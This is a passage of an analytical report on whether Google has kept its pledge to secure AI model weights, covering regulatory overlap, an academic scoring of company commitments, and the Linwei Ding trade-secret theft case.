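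Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents to meet the Californian and European rules, but Google doesn't appear to have done so, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google's framework probably serves that purpose. Its wording has moved closer to both sets of rules. Version 3.1 covers unauthorised modification of weights as well as exfiltration, as SB 53 does, and level 2+ lists almost the same attackers as the European code. The law may therefore have done more than the pledge to bring insiders into Google's written standard. Google still doesn't disclose in the framework how many people can access its weights. Under the European code, the more detailed reports go to the Commission, which doesn't have to publish them.

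The European rules are the strongest candidate for satisfying the pledge's duration clause, since they are binding and cover the same subject in more detail. The main objection is that Google made its promise to the US government, and no federal regulation sets a comparable standard. Google would gain little from declaring the pledge over, because the European duty applies to any sufficiently capable model it offers in Europe, even if it keeps the weights elsewhere. The pledge matters most for models that Google uses only internally, because the AI Act may not apply to a model that never reaches the European market, and SB 53 would require Google only to follow its own rules.

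## What outside assessments and a theft case show about delivery

Outside researchers generally can't inspect how Google guards Gemini's weights, so they judge the pledge by what the company publishes. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, and gave Google one point out of three for weight security. In a criminal case, prosecutors showed that a Google engineer had copied some of the company's AI trade secrets over about a year without Google stopping him.

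### How the study scored companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, because each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish. They stopped gathering documents on 31 December 2024.

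The four researchers began with each company's blog posts, technical reports and safety policies, then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. Since the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a result based on only three indicators is fairly fragile.

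Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. That put it third, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80%), and well above the average of 53.3%. Google scored lowest on its weight security commitment, at 33%.

### Why Google earned one point out of three

The three indicators for weight security correspond to the pledge's three duties. Evidence about access or a secure environment counted only if it concerned model weights, so general good practice in cloud security did not qualify. Evidence about insider threats had to concern the company's models or AI services. Five companies earned points by showing that they had taken some action.

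| Indicator | Google | Amazon | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insider threat detection program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Access limited by job need | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Google missed the first point because Wang and colleagues found no information about weight security in Gemini's training. It missed the second because they found no clear sign of insider threat detection related to Gemini. They gave it the third because Google said it limited access to staff with a business need.

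Google probably should not have received the point for access, by the standard the researchers applied to other companies. The point apparently rests on *How Google Protects Its Production Services*, a general page about the systems that run Google's products. The researchers refused the same point to Cohere, a smaller AI developer, which had said that only employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. They reasoned that securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. They also refused it to Anthropic, whose policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically tie them to weights.

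The zero for insider threats looks harsh, though. In an answer prepared for a summit in October 2023, more than a year before the study's cut-off, Google DeepMind told the British government that Google had a dedicated team for insider threats. Wang and colleagues do not cite that answer when scoring Google, although they cite what Microsoft, Meta and Inflection prepared for the same summit, and both of Microsoft's points for weight security come from its submission. They might still have rejected Google's statement because it covered the whole company rather than Gemini. But they gave Anthropic the point for a policy indicating that it had an insider risk program, and Google had said nearly as much.

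A different pair of scorers could therefore have given Google anything from zero to two points on the same public record. Google scored one point below the three companies at 67%, which is weak evidence that those companies protect their weights better.

But those three companies had published more specific information. OpenAI described research environments built to protect its models, including their weights, and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach them. Microsoft described security controls for its models and said it logged access requests to spot anomalies. Anthropic said it was introducing two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone, specifically to protect weights.

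The researchers scored Google on Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer versions by the end of 2024. This probably had little effect on its weight security score, because the relevant public statements were about Google as a whole rather than one version of Gemini.

### Two averages for the same commitment

The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from how it scores Palantir, a data analysis company that signed in September 2023. In the detailed tables, the researchers give Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. But in the text, they list it among 11 companies that scored zero.

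The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points across the three indicators. The five companies in the table above earned eight, or 16.7%, which rounds to 17%. Adding Palantir's three points brings the total to 11, or 22.9%. The passage that reports this higher average also states that no company received full marks, which can't be right if Palantir's points count. The lower figure is more useful because Palantir's points don't measure how anyone protects weights. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment by either figure.

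Google's score is the same in both calculations. The final version, which Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics, still gives Google 76.7% overall. It omits the tables for individual companies but repeats the 17% average, the 11 zeros and the three scores of 67%. Those figures leave two points between Google and Amazon. Neither scored zero, so each must have one point, and Google's score is still 33%.

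### How much public evidence can establish

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in their study means they found no adequate public evidence of a safeguard, not that the company lacks one. The pledge doesn't require disclosure, so a company could keep it in full and still score zero.

The researchers point out that at least one company met each indicator, in response to the argument that secrecy protects the weights. Anthropic has disclosed that it has an insider risk program, and OpenAI has named the system that controls access to its weights, so other companies can probably disclose more without weakening their security.

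The argument for disclosure is persuasive for general facts. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that Google has an insider threat team, and Google has already told governments about it. The argument is less persuasive for details that would show whether the safeguards work. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the engineers who can copy Gemini's weights to decide whom to recruit, and a description of what sets off an alarm would help an insider avoid it. Google could still publish some useful details, such as the number of people with access or whether one person can copy the weights alone, without helping an attacker much.

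A point is also limited evidence, because the researchers did not test any safeguards. It shows only that a company described one. The researchers did distinguish between plans and practice. They gave Meta no credit for saying that it intended to introduce insider threat detection, and they gave Google no points on weight security for its account of how it was fulfilling the commitments. That seems fair, because Google's account was also partly about plans.

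The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anything, because a company may publish a description in 2024 of a system it built in 2015. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future commitments could report after six months on what they did for each one, which would help show whether they had changed their behaviour.

The scores are also almost two years old. Since the cut-off, Google has told the OECD about its insider threat program and revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times. Google would probably get the point for insider threats in a new round of scoring, even if its security had not changed since 2024.

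### Other assessments of the commitments

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on watermarking, safety research and red-teaming, but less on information sharing and public reporting. They mention no finding by the magazine on weight security. The magazine relied on brief answers from the companies, so its evidence was thinner than that of Wang and colleagues.

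Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, concentrated on red-teaming and on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Google's bounty program technically met the commitment, but it excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for a project called AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often in a weak form. (The article's author disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind.)

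The article did not cover weight security, but the pledge has the same weakness as the commitment on bounties. Outsiders could read the rules of Google's bounty program and see what it left out. They have no comparable document for an "appropriately secure environment", so they would find it much harder to notice if Google had met that requirement only technically.

None of these assessors examined Google's safeguards from inside the company. An auditor with access could, for example, try to copy a test file to see whether anyone noticed. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. He was talking about testing AI models, but the argument applies at least as well to weight security.

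### The theft of Google's AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. His last upload was 11 weeks before Google signed the pledge. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, but in February 2025 the department raised the figure to more than 1,000.

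According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* (2026), the jury found that Ding stole secrets about Google's technology for building AI models: its specialised AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. Ding was meanwhile setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

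The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* describes data loss prevention software that Google used to monitor and log certain data transfers. Prosecutors said that Ding got around it by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. In December 2023 he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building, which made it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

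Accounts differ on what alerted Google. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, citing the indictment, reports that Google was first alerted in late 2023, when it learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then checked surveillance footage and discovered the trick with the badge. According to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*, Google became alarmed after Ding uploaded more files that December. If those uploads alerted Google, its own monitoring may have worked, at least by then. In either case, at least seven months had passed since the last of the uploads that began in 2022.

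In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

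The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October 2026, while his appeal was pending, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

### What the Ding case shows about insider detection

The case does not show that Google broke the pledge. Ding finished the main series of uploads before Google signed, and the files were not weights. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after the pledge, but they were already in his personal account.

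The case does cast doubt on the standard Google accepted, which was to guard the weights against insiders as well as it guarded its most valuable trade secrets. Those secrets plausibly included the designs of its AI supercomputers. When Google signed in July 2023, it apparently did not know that one of its engineers, Ding, had just spent a year copying those designs. Google could have given Gemini's weights the same protection and still left them exposed to someone like him.

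The judge's description of the theft makes this more worrying. Ding does not appear to have been a trained spy backed by a government, yet he evaded Google's software with an ordinary note-taking application. A foreign intelligence service that recruited an engineer could presumably do better.

Limiting access by job need might not have helped much either. The US Department of Justice said Google gave Ding access to confidential information for his work, which included developing the software for its data centres. Access limits reduce the number of people who could steal something, but they don't stop a person whose job requires access. A company needs a way to detect theft by those people, or a rule that nobody can copy the most sensitive files alone.

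The case is also a reason for caution about Google's statements to governments. Ding still worked at Google when Google DeepMind told the British government about the insider threat team, and the company does not seem to have discovered his earlier uploads by then. The statement may have been accurate, but the team's existence did not mean that it had caught Ding.

Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. To show that Google had done so, prosecutors pointed to its guards, cameras and badge readers as well as its software. Ding's theft convictions imply that these measures were legally reasonable, even though he got past them.

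The case is limited as evidence about weights because Ding took documents, which are small and easy to disguise. A leading model's weights are too large to paste into a note, and transferring them should be much easier to spot if Google watches for it. Google has also had three years since the discovery to improve its defences. A single case also can't show how often Google catches insiders, because the company may have stopped others without a public prosecution, and court records would not include a thief whom nobody noticed.
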